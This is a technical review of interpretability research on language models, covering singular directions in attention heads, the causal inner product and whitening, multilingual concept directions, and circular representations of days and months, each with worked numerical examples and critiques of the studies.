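Removing these directions weakened the background's influence while preserving, and even improving, bird recognition. This is half of a double dissociation for a group of directions. The other half would require removing directions for birds and checking that the model still recognised backgrounds. The advantage over removing whole heads is also small. When Gentile and colleagues tried to suppress nudity and violence in the same way, the effect was weak. Unsafe captions retrieved the matching safe image among the top ten results 29.5% of the time, up from 29.3%, compared with 46.3% for a model trained for the purpose.

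A readable label can also be misleading. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) examines how GPT-2 Small chooses between "he" and "she" at the end of sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't". In one head of the last layer, the direction with the largest singular value points towards "herself", "her" and "hers". Its average input was 0.755 when the sentence called for "he" and 0.774 when it called for "she". The direction adds feminine words to the output almost equally in both cases, so it contributes very little to the choice. A direction with similar words in another head did distinguish the two cases, with average inputs of −0.273 for "he" and 0.652 for "she".

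### Learning which directions a task needs

To find the directions that matter for a task, Ahmad and colleagues gave every singular direction in GPT-2 Small's attention and feed-forward matrices a mask value m between 0 and 1. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the masks, to minimise

KL(full model ‖ masked model) + λ × (sum of all mask values)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the masked model's predictions differ from the full model's. The second term pushes masks towards zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

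Pruning a direction in the output-value or feed-forward matrices replaces its value with the one it would have had on a corrupted prompt, a similar sentence with a different answer. The pruned direction can therefore still supply everything the two prompts have in common, such as the structure of the sentence. In the query-key matrices, the mask simply shrinks the direction's contribution.

Ahmad and colleagues used three tasks. In indirect object identification, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the greater-than task, it completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a number above 14. In the third task, the model chooses a pronoun.

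| Task | Directions pruned | Divergence | Accuracy, pruned and full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95% | 0.23 | Not reported | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 97% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which the pruned and full models give the same top prediction. The pruned model stays close to the full model on the pronoun task but shows a noticeable loss on the indirect object task. On the greater-than task, it usually gave a different number from the full model, but many numbers are correct for each prompt, so without an accuracy figure it is unclear how often the different number was wrong.

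The learned selection gave much lower divergence than choosing the directions with the largest singular values or choosing at random. So it matters which directions are chosen, and singular values are a poor guide to choosing them. But all three selections come from the same set of singular directions, so comparing them does not test whether singular directions work better than other perpendicular axes.

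The results show that a small set of directions is enough to reproduce much of the model's behaviour on a narrow task, but they don't show that those directions are separable. In the network that computed a AND b, a mask would keep the directions for a and b and prune everything else. Those two directions would be enough to reproduce the output, but neither would have an effect on its own. Training also sets all the masks together, so the value for one direction depends on which others remain.

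### Three directions in one head

Ahmad and colleagues looked most closely at head 6 of layer 9 (written 9.6), which earlier work had identified as a "name mover", a head that attends to names and copies them to the output. They found three roles among the singular directions of its query-key matrix.

| Direction, by rank of singular value | Assigned role | Evidence | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Detects the start of the text | Far higher scores for the first token than for any other | 0.53 |
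| 7th | Separates names from actions | Average score of +3.52 for names and −4.44 for verbs | 0.64 |
| 28th | Detects prominent names | 5.22 for the first "Kevin", 2.07 for the second, 0.50 for "the" | 0.97 |

The seventh direction has the clearest role, since its scores for names and verbs hardly overlap. The role of the 28th is less certain. Its scores for the word "and" were between 2.92 and 3.85, higher than its score for the second "Kevin", so it may partly respond to a word's position in the sentence. In indirect object prompts, "and" is always next to a name.

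Several orthogonal directions can also share the same role. In head 9.1, on the greater-than task, the 31st direction gave its highest score to the relevant year on every prompt, the third did so on 99.8% of prompts, and four others did so on between 73% and 91%. One of these six directions had a mask near zero, so a direction can have the right attention pattern without being needed.

In the main causal test, which concerned pronouns, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the input to each gender-linked direction with the average input from sentences of the opposite gender. In sentences that called for "he", the log ratio of the model's probabilities for "he" and "she" was initially 2.53, meaning "he" was about 13 times as likely. The swap lowered the log ratio to −1.10 and changed 83.5% of the "he" predictions to "she". In sentences that called for "she", it reversed only 4.7% of the predictions.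 Doubling the swap's strength raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and a fivefold increase reversed every prediction in both cases.

These directions clearly influence the choice of pronoun, but reversing it reliably required changes larger than the model normally produces. The test also added each change to the residual stream after the last layer, even for directions in earlier heads, so the changes bypassed the later layers, where perpendicular directions may interact. The test did not measure whether other behaviour stayed the same.

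Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several of these gaps. They analysed each matrix in isolation, which may hide interactions between heads. They note that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions match causally relevant subroutines, and that their masks can select only along fixed axes, although a computation might lie between those axes. They tested only GPT-2 Small on standard tasks, and say they have not fully established what each direction causes.

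### Why training might align singular vectors with features

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) supply some of the missing justification in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They point out the need to explain both why a singular vector would match a feature at all and why several would match at once, which requires the features themselves to be nearly perpendicular.

Franco and colleagues added an attention head to the small network that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. The network's activations are sums of features, each present at random with a random strength, and the network learns to recover the features from the sum. They trained the head to attend when one chosen feature was present in the query and another in the key.

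With 20 features in 10 dimensions and no attention head, the features formed 10 pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When the head was added, the two chosen features became perpendicular to each other and to all the rest. The head's matrix had a single large singular value, whose singular vectors matched the two features. In a larger run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to detect 20 pairs, and all 40 features matched singular vectors. The pairs that required the most attention had the largest singular values.

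A theorem describes the match for a single pair. Let the columns of a matrix X be all the features that can appear in a query, and let G = XXᵀ. If the head should respond to feature x in the query, the trained query-key matrix has one term, and its query direction u is proportional to

G⁻¹x

The same holds for the key. Franco and colleagues call this the whitened feature. Whitening rescales a space so that it has equal spread in every direction. u·r is proportional to the inner product of x and r after whitening both.

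For example, suppose x is (1, 0) and the only other feature is (0.6, 0.8). Then u is proportional to (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the other feature and about 37 degrees from x. The other feature cannot affect the projection onto u, so u is the right direction for detecting x. But it is unsuitable for changing x, because moving an activation one unit along u adds 1.25 units of x and also removes 0.75 units of the other feature. If the features are spread evenly, G is a multiple of the identity matrix, so u and x are the same direction.

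The proof is narrower than this summary suggests. When there are more features than dimensions, generally no matrix can respond to the chosen pair and ignore every other pair, so the proof uses a target head built from the whitened features. This is a natural choice because it is the best approximation to such a matrix in squared error. The proof shows that training to match the target's attention weights has only one solution, the target itself, so the whitening in the conclusion comes from the choice of target.

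The network's training penalises interference between features. A separate theorem shows that if one pair of features already matches the head's singular vectors, and a second pair can become perpendicular to the first without making the attention less accurate, then the best solution makes the second pair perpendicular to the first. During training, Franco and colleagues saw the first singular vector reach its final position at about step 1,500. The second shifted until about step 4,000, and the second feature then moved abruptly, which fits the theorem.

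Real features are not evenly spread. Franco and colleagues used sparse autoencoder dictionaries as a stand-in for GPT-2's features and computed a measure of unevenness, which is zero for an even spread and ranged from 10 to 55 across layers. Their theorem for approximately even features gives a useful limit only when this measure is below about 0.11 for both queries and keys, so it does not cover GPT-2.

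They tested the gap by stretching the small network's features along a random direction, freezing them, and training only the head. The average cosine between a feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75 even near the largest unevenness measured in GPT-2. A cosine of 0.75 is an angle of 41 degrees, and a random direction in 10 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.6 with the closest of 10 perpendicular axes, so the match is weaker than it sounds. Multiplying the singular vectors by G, which undoes the whitening, improved the match considerably. This supports the theorem, but it also means the raw singular vectors are not the features when the spread is uneven.

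### Evidence from trained language models

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether features align with singular vectors. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and those features match singular vectors, only a few of the 64 terms should account for the attention. They call this sparse attention decomposition. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so they decomposed the score of the attended token minus the average score of the other tokens.

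The study examined 12 attention heads in Pythia-160M, a small language model with published checkpoints from throughout training. Earlier work had linked these heads to indirect object identification. The number of singular directions needed to account for a head's attention on the test prompt fell during training, and by the end it was usually between one and four. In GPT-2, the average number over 128 prompts was also small for most heads.

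The count is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total. Because terms can be negative, the count can make a decomposition look simpler than it is. If four terms contribute 6, 3, −2 and −3, the total is 4 and the first term alone exceeds it, so the count is one even though the other three terms are far from negligible. A second measure, which uses the absolute size of every term, also showed the decomposition becoming sparser during training.

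The sparsity depends on the particular singular directions, not merely on a few singular values being much larger than the rest. In a control, Franco and colleagues rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, and the sparsity did not develop. The comparisons by Ahmad and colleagues could not establish that the particular directions matter.

The largest contributions in Pythia often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. Each contribution is a singular value multiplied by projections, so large projections can make up for a small singular value. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) gives independent evidence that these directions are not just noise. It compares the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with those expected of random matrices. In some types of matrix, the smallest singular values, as well as the largest,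 showed pronounced departures from randomness. Compressing a model by discarding the directions with the smallest singular values could remove those a head depends on most.

The sparsity could also arise because a head's singular vectors follow the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not those directions are features. In the same comparison, *Small Singular Values Matter* found considerable overlap between the singular vectors and the principal components of the activations wherever the singular values departed from randomness. A random rotation would destroy that match too. Subtracting the average of the other tokens removes anything all the keys share, which weakens this explanation for the keys but not for the queries. Franco and colleagues accept that some singular vectors may match directions that are merely over-represented among the features.

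Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so a head has a different query-key matrix for each distance between tokens. Franco and colleagues trained a version of their small network with this encoding and decomposed the matrix for a distance of zero. The features, including a pair whose importance depended on distance, still matched its singular vectors. Pythia also uses this encoding, but GPT-2 does not.

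### When a head serves more features than it has dimensions

A head with 64 dimensions has only 64 pairs of singular vectors. Franco and colleagues studied what happens when a head has more pairs of features to detect than dimensions, by giving the head in their small network 5 dimensions and between 5 and 10 feature pairs. The feature pairs that required the most attention kept their own singular vectors. The least important feature pairs all shared the pair of singular vectors that had the smallest singular value.

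The head cannot distinguish pairs that share a term. Suppose it should attend when the query mentions a country and the key mentions its capital, or when the query mentions an author and the key mentions a book. If both pairs use the same term, a country in the query also raises the score of a book. The same pattern appeared with 10 dimensions and up to 20 pairs. In such a head, most singular vectors correspond to one feature each, but the weakest does not. Weak directions in language models therefore need particular care, because some contribute heavily to attention.

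Even perfect alignment within each head would not give the whole model one set of perpendicular parts. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads with 64 query directions each, for a total of 9,216 directions in a 768-dimensional space. Some may coincide, and Franco and colleagues cite evidence that certain singular vectors are nearly identical across heads. But unless all the directions fall on the same 768 axes, directions from different heads must overlap. Changing an activation along one head's singular direction will then change the input to some other heads along several of their own directions.

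## An inner product built to make separable concepts orthogonal

Principal components and singular directions are orthogonal under the ordinary Euclidean inner product. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out that nothing in a language model's training singles out this inner product. They propose another, chosen to make concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently of one another.

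### Causally separable concepts

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a variable that depends on the context, affects the next word, and could change while everything else stays fixed. They consider only concepts with two values, such as male and female, and identify each concept with pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen".

Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English–French and English–Russian are not causally separable, because no word can be both French and Russian.

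Causal separability is a fact about language that a person can check without looking at a network. Checking it doesn't show whether a network can change one concept without disturbing the other.

### Reading a concept and changing it

The framework covers only the last step of a language model. The model has turned the context into a vector λ, the embedding, and holds a vector γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary, the unembedding. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), so the log ratio of the probabilities of "queen" and "king" is

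λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the differences for all such pairs point the same way, their shared direction u represents gender among the word vectors, and λ·u measures how strongly the context favours a female word. To change gender without changing language, a researcher must add a vector a to λ such that a·u is positive and a·v is zero, where v is the English–French direction. Adding u itself works only if u and v are perpendicular in the Euclidean sense.

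Training does not ensure that separable concepts are orthogonal. An invertible change to the word vectors, offset by a matching change to the context vectors, can alter the angle between u and v without affecting any prediction, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment about word embeddings. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that a vector used for reading and a vector used for steering transform differently under such a change. Although a computer stores both as lists of the same length, using one as the other presupposes an inner product.

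### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as any inner product under which the word directions of every two causally separable concepts are orthogonal. Finding one directly would require estimating directions for thousands of concepts, so they add an assumption about the vocabulary. Under this assumption, learning that a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is French should reveal almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They use the vocabulary because language and gender could easily be correlated in ordinary text.

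Suppose that a causal inner product exists and that there are as many mutually causally separable concepts as dimensions, with directions that span the space. Under the assumption, Park and colleagues then derive a family of candidates, of which they use the simplest:

⟨u, v⟩ = u·(C⁻¹v)

Here C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary. The derivation leaves one positive number per dimension undetermined, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1, saying they have no principle for choosing. This is equivalent to whitening the word vectors and then using the Euclidean inner product. Whitening also gave the right directions for detecting features in attention heads.

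For a two-dimensional example, let C have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so that C⁻¹ has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Take u = (1, 0) for gender and v = (1, 1) for language. Their Euclidean inner product is 1, and they meet at 45 degrees. But C⁻¹v is (0, 1), so their causal inner product is 0. Conversely, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a Euclidean inner product of 0 but a causal inner product of −1, which gives an angle of 135 degrees.

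The difference matters for steering. The table shows how much two possible additions to the context vector change the reading of each concept.

| Added to the context vector | Change in gender | Change in language |
|---|---|---|
| u = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| C⁻¹u = (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

Adding u pushes the output towards French as well as towards female words, while adding C⁻¹u changes only gender.

### Why the inference runs one way

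The definition makes causally separable concepts orthogonal, but it does not imply that orthogonal directions are causally separable, let alone that a network can change them separately. Any two non-parallel directions are orthogonal under some inner product, so orthogonality under a suitably chosen one is trivial.

If a researcher takes the dot product of each word vector with C⁻¹u and with C⁻¹v, the covariance of the two results across the vocabulary is exactly u·(C⁻¹v), the causal inner product of u and v. A causal inner product of zero therefore means only that the two results are uncorrelated, which doesn't establish that they are independent or that the concepts are separable.

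Concepts that are nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product are not always causally separable. In Park and colleagues' results for LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, English–French and German–Spanish are nearly orthogonal, but they don't meet the definition of causally separable because no word can be both French and Spanish.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) found something similar in simulations. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, they generated binary concepts with known, random dependencies and trained small models to predict the missing values. Given enough dimensions, the models tended to learn directions that were nearly orthogonal under the Euclidean inner product, without whitening, whether or not the concepts were related.

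### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues compute C from the vocabulary without using any concept labels, so whether it makes causally separable concepts orthogonal is an empirical question. They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, mostly grammatical changes such as singular to plural. For each concept, they took 4 to 63 pairs of words and averaged the differences between the two words in each pair. The differences for a concept generally pointed in a similar direction, except when the pairs linked a thing to one of its parts, such as "bus" and "seats".

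Most concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, and the exceptions formed blocks of related concepts, such as verb forms and language pairs. Some of these overlaps follow arithmetically from two pairs sharing a language. If the vectors for English, French and German were perpendicular and equally long, English–French and French–German would still have a cosine of −0.5. Other overlaps depend more on the words themselves. Capitalisation, for example, overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules.

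The Euclidean inner product also made most causally separable pairs nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2, which surprised Park and colleagues. The causal inner product did better on some concepts, notably the difference between common and uncommon words. In Google's Gemma-2B, the causal inner product reflected the concepts' meanings, but the Euclidean one did not.

They also steered the model by adding C⁻¹u to the context vector. The gender vector raised the log ratio of "queen" to "king" and barely changed that of "King" to "king". This is weaker evidence of separability than it seems, because only the softmax follows the context vector, so there are no later layers in which the concepts could interact. For any prompt, the change in a log ratio is the steering strength times an inner product between two fixed vectors, and the experiment confirms those inner products.

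The actual predictions were messier. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", moderate steering towards female words made "her" the most likely continuation. "Her" was already the fourth most likely before any steering, presumably as the beginning of "hereditary". The model uses the same vector for the pronoun and the word fragment, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely.

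### The objection that whitening makes everything nearly orthogonal

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the framework to categories without a natural opposite, such as "animal". It predicts, for example, that the step from "mammal" to "bird" is orthogonal to the direction for "animal", and that the categories at one level of a hierarchy form the corners of a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions).

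Two forum posts from 2024 argue that these patterns appear almost everywhere. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reran the published code on two new sets of words. One set grouped emotion words under headings such as joy and sadness. The other grouped unrelated objects into five "categories", one beginning with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". Words for joy had readings spread around zero on the sadness direction, contrary to the post's prediction that opposites would have negative readings. The nonsense categories also gave nearly orthogonal directions and formed simplices.

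In the longer post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) found the same patterns after replacing the trained word vectors with random ones, so the patterns cannot come from training.

They explain this with an invented language of six words, a to f, in a space of at least six dimensions. Whitening makes the six vectors perpendicular and equally long, whatever they were before. If a, b and c are called "bleggs", the step from a to b is orthogonal to the blegg direction a + b + c, because (b − a)·(a + b + c) = 1 − 1 = 0. This made-up category satisfies the prediction exactly, and so would any other grouping of the letters.

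Real models have more tokens than dimensions (LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions), so whitening cannot make all the token vectors perpendicular. But the cosines between random directions in n dimensions average zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.016 for LLaMA-2. A grid of cosines between 27 unrelated directions should therefore contain values near zero.

The objection undermines near-orthogonality as evidence of meaningful structure. It does not refute the definition, which implies nothing about joy and sadness unless they are causally separable. Another complaint in the posts is that making opposites orthogonal prevents steering in both directions. This is less of a problem for two-valued concepts, because a model can be steered either way along a single direction from joy to sadness. According to Yao and colleagues, the dispute is about which inner product,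 if any, justifies calling two concepts orthogonal.

### Eight languages in three models

One reply is to study only the pairs that are not nearly orthogonal. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept that whitening in many dimensions can produce near-orthogonality, and ask whether the deviations from orthogonality follow known relationships between languages.

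They used four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), which give 28 bilingual contrasts. For each contrast, they averaged the vector differences between words and their translations, using only words that the model represents as single tokens. They did this in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and added three concepts unrelated to language.

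Most contrasts had a consistent direction, though it was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish. Most contrasts that did not share a language were nearly orthogonal. The remaining overlaps were larger for related languages. Marinov and colleagues conclude that languages are largely separable but not independent.

Of the 378 possible pairs of contrasts, 168 share a language and would overlap anyway. The informative pairs share no language, such as English–French and German–Spanish. Suppose the eight language vectors have length one, with inner products of 0.2 within a family and zero between families. These two contrasts then have a cosine of 0.2 solely because of family resemblance, which is more than ten times the chance level for 4,096 dimensions.

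Marinov and colleagues support their conclusion with heatmaps but no statistical test, and factors other than relatedness could explain the overlaps. Overlaps were also larger for languages that the models represent poorly. Spelling conventions may contribute, since contrasts involving German overlapped with capitalisation, as they had in LLaMA-2.

A test on whole passages is more convincing. Marinov and colleagues took random passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia and measured each passage's context vector along the contrast directions. Directions involving French or Spanish clearly separated the French passages from the Spanish ones, while the two groups largely overlapped along the male–female and German–English directions. The Italian–Portuguese direction also separated them somewhat, though it involves neither language. Whitening cannot have created this result, because the product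 of a context vector and a word direction is the same in any coordinates.

Languages within a family also formed simplices, roughly orthogonal to the direction for the family. Nonsense categories do this too, so the shape is weak evidence of a hierarchy. The distances within it are more informative, because closely related languages were nearer to each other. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes such patterns instead to how often words appear near one another, an explanation that does not require exactly orthogonal concept directions.

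Adding a contrast's direction to the model's context vector shifted the log ratios between translated words in the expected direction, by amounts that varied with the language pair. Some average shift in that direction is guaranteed for the word pairs that define u, because adding C⁻¹u changes their mean log ratio by a multiple of u·(C⁻¹u), which is always positive. Changing the text the model writes is a harder test, and Marinov and colleagues found only limited control, which depended heavily on the context and on how the model splits words into tokens. They suggest that a safety filter developed in English might partly carry over to related languages, but they did not test one.

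### Constant log ratios and changing probabilities

Even a perfect intervention on log ratios can change the probabilities of unrelated words. Suppose that after "He is my" a model gives "father" a probability of 0.60, "mother" 0.05 and "friend" 0.35. Steering raises the score of "mother" by 3 and leaves the other two scores unchanged. After the softmax, "mother" has a probability of 0.51, "father" 0.31 and "friend" 0.18. The probability of "friend" has fallen by about half, even though its ratio to "father" is the same as before.

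In a follow-up paper, *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), who include all three proposers of the causal inner product, criticize the earlier approach and argue that no single flat geometry is enough. In their method, dual steering, the covariance matrix weights each word by its current probability, so the matrix differs between contexts and changes during steering. They prove that if a linear classifier captures the concept perfectly, and the concept's probability factors out from everything else, dual steering reaches the target with the least possible change to the rest of the distribution.

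In tests on Gemma-3-4B and an image–text model, dual steering preserved unrelated outputs better than the usual method of adding the classifier's direction, even when the assumptions did not hold exactly. These experiments also covered only the final layer. Most steering is done in earlier layers, and neither version of the theory provides an inner product for them.

### What the spectrum of the inner product adds

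Whitening can still be useful in practice. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on unwhitened word vectors found no meaningful features. But whitening rescales the space along the eigenvectors of C, shrinking the directions with the most variance, and this might help even if those eigenvectors had no special meaning.

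In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested this by moving concept directions from one language to another. They whitened each language's space with a variant of C, found the rotation that best matched the two spaces, and used it to predict a concept's direction in the second language. As a control, they kept the eigenvalues of C but replaced its eigenvectors with random ones. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the real eigenvectors beat a rotation without whitening in 50.3% of cases, compared with 51.0% for the random eigenvectors.

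The real eigenvectors therefore gave no measurable advantage. However, neither version improved on the plain rotation, so there was little benefit to explain. The result is evidence against using the causal inner product to transfer concepts between languages, but weaker evidence about whether C⁻¹u is the right vector for steering within one language.

Acharya and colleagues also found that concepts occupy different parts of the spectrum in the two spaces. They estimated 27 concept directions from the models' final-layer activations and compared them with the eigenvectors of C. The eigenvectors that hold 92.6% of the word vectors' variance contained, on average, only half of a concept direction's squared length, compared with 75.8% of a random direction's. The two smallest Llama models and one other did not show this gap. Directions computed from the word vectors tended instead to lie along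 high-variance eigenvectors.

They suggest that transformers may rotate meaning into low-variance directions as they process text. The causal inner product may offer a simpler explanation. If the vector that changes a concept is C⁻¹u, it is u with each component divided by the matching eigenvalue of C, which is the variance along that axis. With variances of 4 and 1, a word direction (1, 1) becomes (0.25, 1), which has 94% of its squared length along the low-variance axis. The framework would therefore predict a shift towards low variance, although the experiment was not designed to test this.

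In some models, a steering vector's position in the spectrum also affects its side effects. Acharya and colleagues split each concept vector into orthogonal parts and added either the part along the top 10% of eigenvectors (high variance) or the part along the bottom 10% (low variance). They measured damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 383% and the low-variance part by 223%. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern at steering strengths the researchers chose after seeing the results, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B did not.

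## Days of the week: a concept that occupies a plane

Most of the concepts in the previous section had two values, such as male and female, which a single direction can represent. The days of the week have seven values and form a cycle. Arranging them along a line would put the first and last days far apart. A circle can place every day between its neighbours, but it needs two dimensions.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025, first posted in 2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circles of this kind in language models. Any two perpendicular axes can describe such a circle, but neither axis is a concept on its own.

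### How clustering revealed the circles

Engels and colleagues searched for circles in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders by grouping similar directions. A dictionary tends to spread many directions around a circle, each close to its neighbours, so grouping should gather the whole circle into one cluster. Two directions would be enough to rebuild the circle, but nearly every point would then need both, and training penalises each extra active direction.

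For GPT-2 Small, they sorted about 25,000 dictionary directions into 1,000 clusters and inspected about half of the clusters by eye. For each cluster, they rebuilt activations from its directions alone and plotted the result along its principal components. Three clusters showed circles in calendar order: the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

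In Mistral 7B, the researchers inspected about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 clusters. They again found circles for the days and months, with "winter" between December and January on the months circle, but no other clear example. Such circles seem to be rare, or at least hard to find this way.

### Why neither axis works alone

If points are spread evenly around the circle x² + y² = 1, their projections onto the two perpendicular axes are uncorrelated but not independent, as with the sphere in the first section. The value of x determines y except for its sign. The variance is also the same along both axes, so a spectral method cannot distinguish them from any other perpendicular pair.

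Now place the days on the circle like the hours on a clock, with Monday at the top.

| Day | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Wednesday | 0.97 | −0.22 |
| Thursday | 0.43 | −0.90 |
| Friday | −0.43 | −0.90 |
| Saturday | −0.97 | −0.22 |
| Sunday | −0.78 | 0.62 |

Ablating x leaves only y, which is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. Ablating y leaves only x, which differs for all seven days but puts Monday between Thursday and Friday.

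Steering with a fixed vector also fails, because the change needed depends on the starting day. Moving from Monday to Tuesday adds 0.78 to x and subtracts 0.38 from y, while moving from Thursday to Friday subtracts 0.87 from x and leaves y unchanged. Moving every day forward by one takes a rotation of about 51 degrees, which makes the new x depend on both the old x and the old y.

### Features that cannot be split

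Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- The parts are active on different inputs. Their example is a set of dog breeds, each with its own direction.

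Every two-dimensional normal distribution meets the first condition, because rotating it to its principal axes makes the coordinates independent. The evenly filled circle meets neither condition. It looks the same after any rotation, so in every orientation each coordinate limits the values the other can take, and both are nonzero at almost every point. Engels and colleagues call the first condition "separable", but it describes only the distribution of activations, not the effect of an intervention.

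Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so they measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing a reveals about b, and it is zero when they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band:

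M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < 0.1 × the root mean square of v·f + c)

The maximum is over all directions v and offsets c. If many points lie in such a band, the feature may be a mixture, with a lower-dimensional part that accounts for those points. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

| Points | Separability index (bits) | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|
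| Days of the week in GPT-2 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Artificial irreducible feature | 2.68 | 0.18 |
| Artificial mixture | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Artificial feature with nearly independent parts | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The days fall between the artificial extremes, but their mixture index is surprisingly high. If all seven days were equally common and sat exactly at the corners of a regular heptagon, a narrow band could hold at most two of them, or 29% of the points. Differences in intensity pull some points towards the centre, which may partly explain the high index.

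Engels and colleagues averaged each measure over several planes and ranked all 1,000 clusters by S × (1 − M). The cluster for days of the week ranked 9th, the one for years 15th and the one for months 28th. With another reasonable way of combining the two measures, the months cluster fell to 105th. The researchers do not know whether the other high-scoring clusters are features that nobody has managed to interpret. The measures help narrow a search, but a high score is weak evidence that a particular cluster is a unit.

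### Changing the day inside a model

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday questions correct (of 49) | Month questions correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does about as well as random guessing, which would give 7 and 12 correct answers. A circle in the activations therefore does not show that a model can calculate with it.

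For the other two models, they took the activation at the word for the day or month, reduced it to its first five principal components, and fitted a linear map from those components to the circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of it with its average over all the questions. If the answer changed to match the new day, the circle alone was enough to represent the day.

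In the early layers of both models, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the replacement day. It usually worked better than swapping all five principal components, even though the circle lies within them. The comparison is not quite fair, because swapping the five components left the rest of the activation in place, and the rest could still contain information about the original day.

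After the intervention at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the intended new answer was typically about 13 times as likely as the original one (the average log ratio of original to new was −2.58). With the plane from the clustering, which was found without these questions, it was about 7 times as likely (−2.01). That plane also worked at layer 6 (−2.32), where the map fitted at layer 8 left the two answers about equally likely. This is good evidence that the clustering found something the model uses.

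They also moved activations to points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle, which neither axis gives on its own. But because the method replaces everything outside the circle's plane with an average, it cannot show whether the day can change without disturbing other concepts.

### Where the addition happens

Engels and colleagues conclude that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, give reason to doubt this for a related model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model seems to answer "what month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 into February.

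They trained a small subspace to hold the result of each task, then swapped its contents between prompts. Moving the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and such swaps succeeded about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. Moving the result of a month question into an ordinary addition never produced a month. It produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct.

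The model combines its two inputs at layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18, they found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal arithmetic. Each circle lies in a plane with a sine axis and a cosine axis. So the calendar circle may represent the day or month in the question and later the answer, while the addition happens in other planes.

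### A ring or seven separate states

If the days lie on a circle, the points between them may also mean something. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fitted a smooth curve through the representations of the days in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along the curve at layer 28 moved the model's answer steadily through the days in order, while steering in a straight line made it jump between non-adjacent days.

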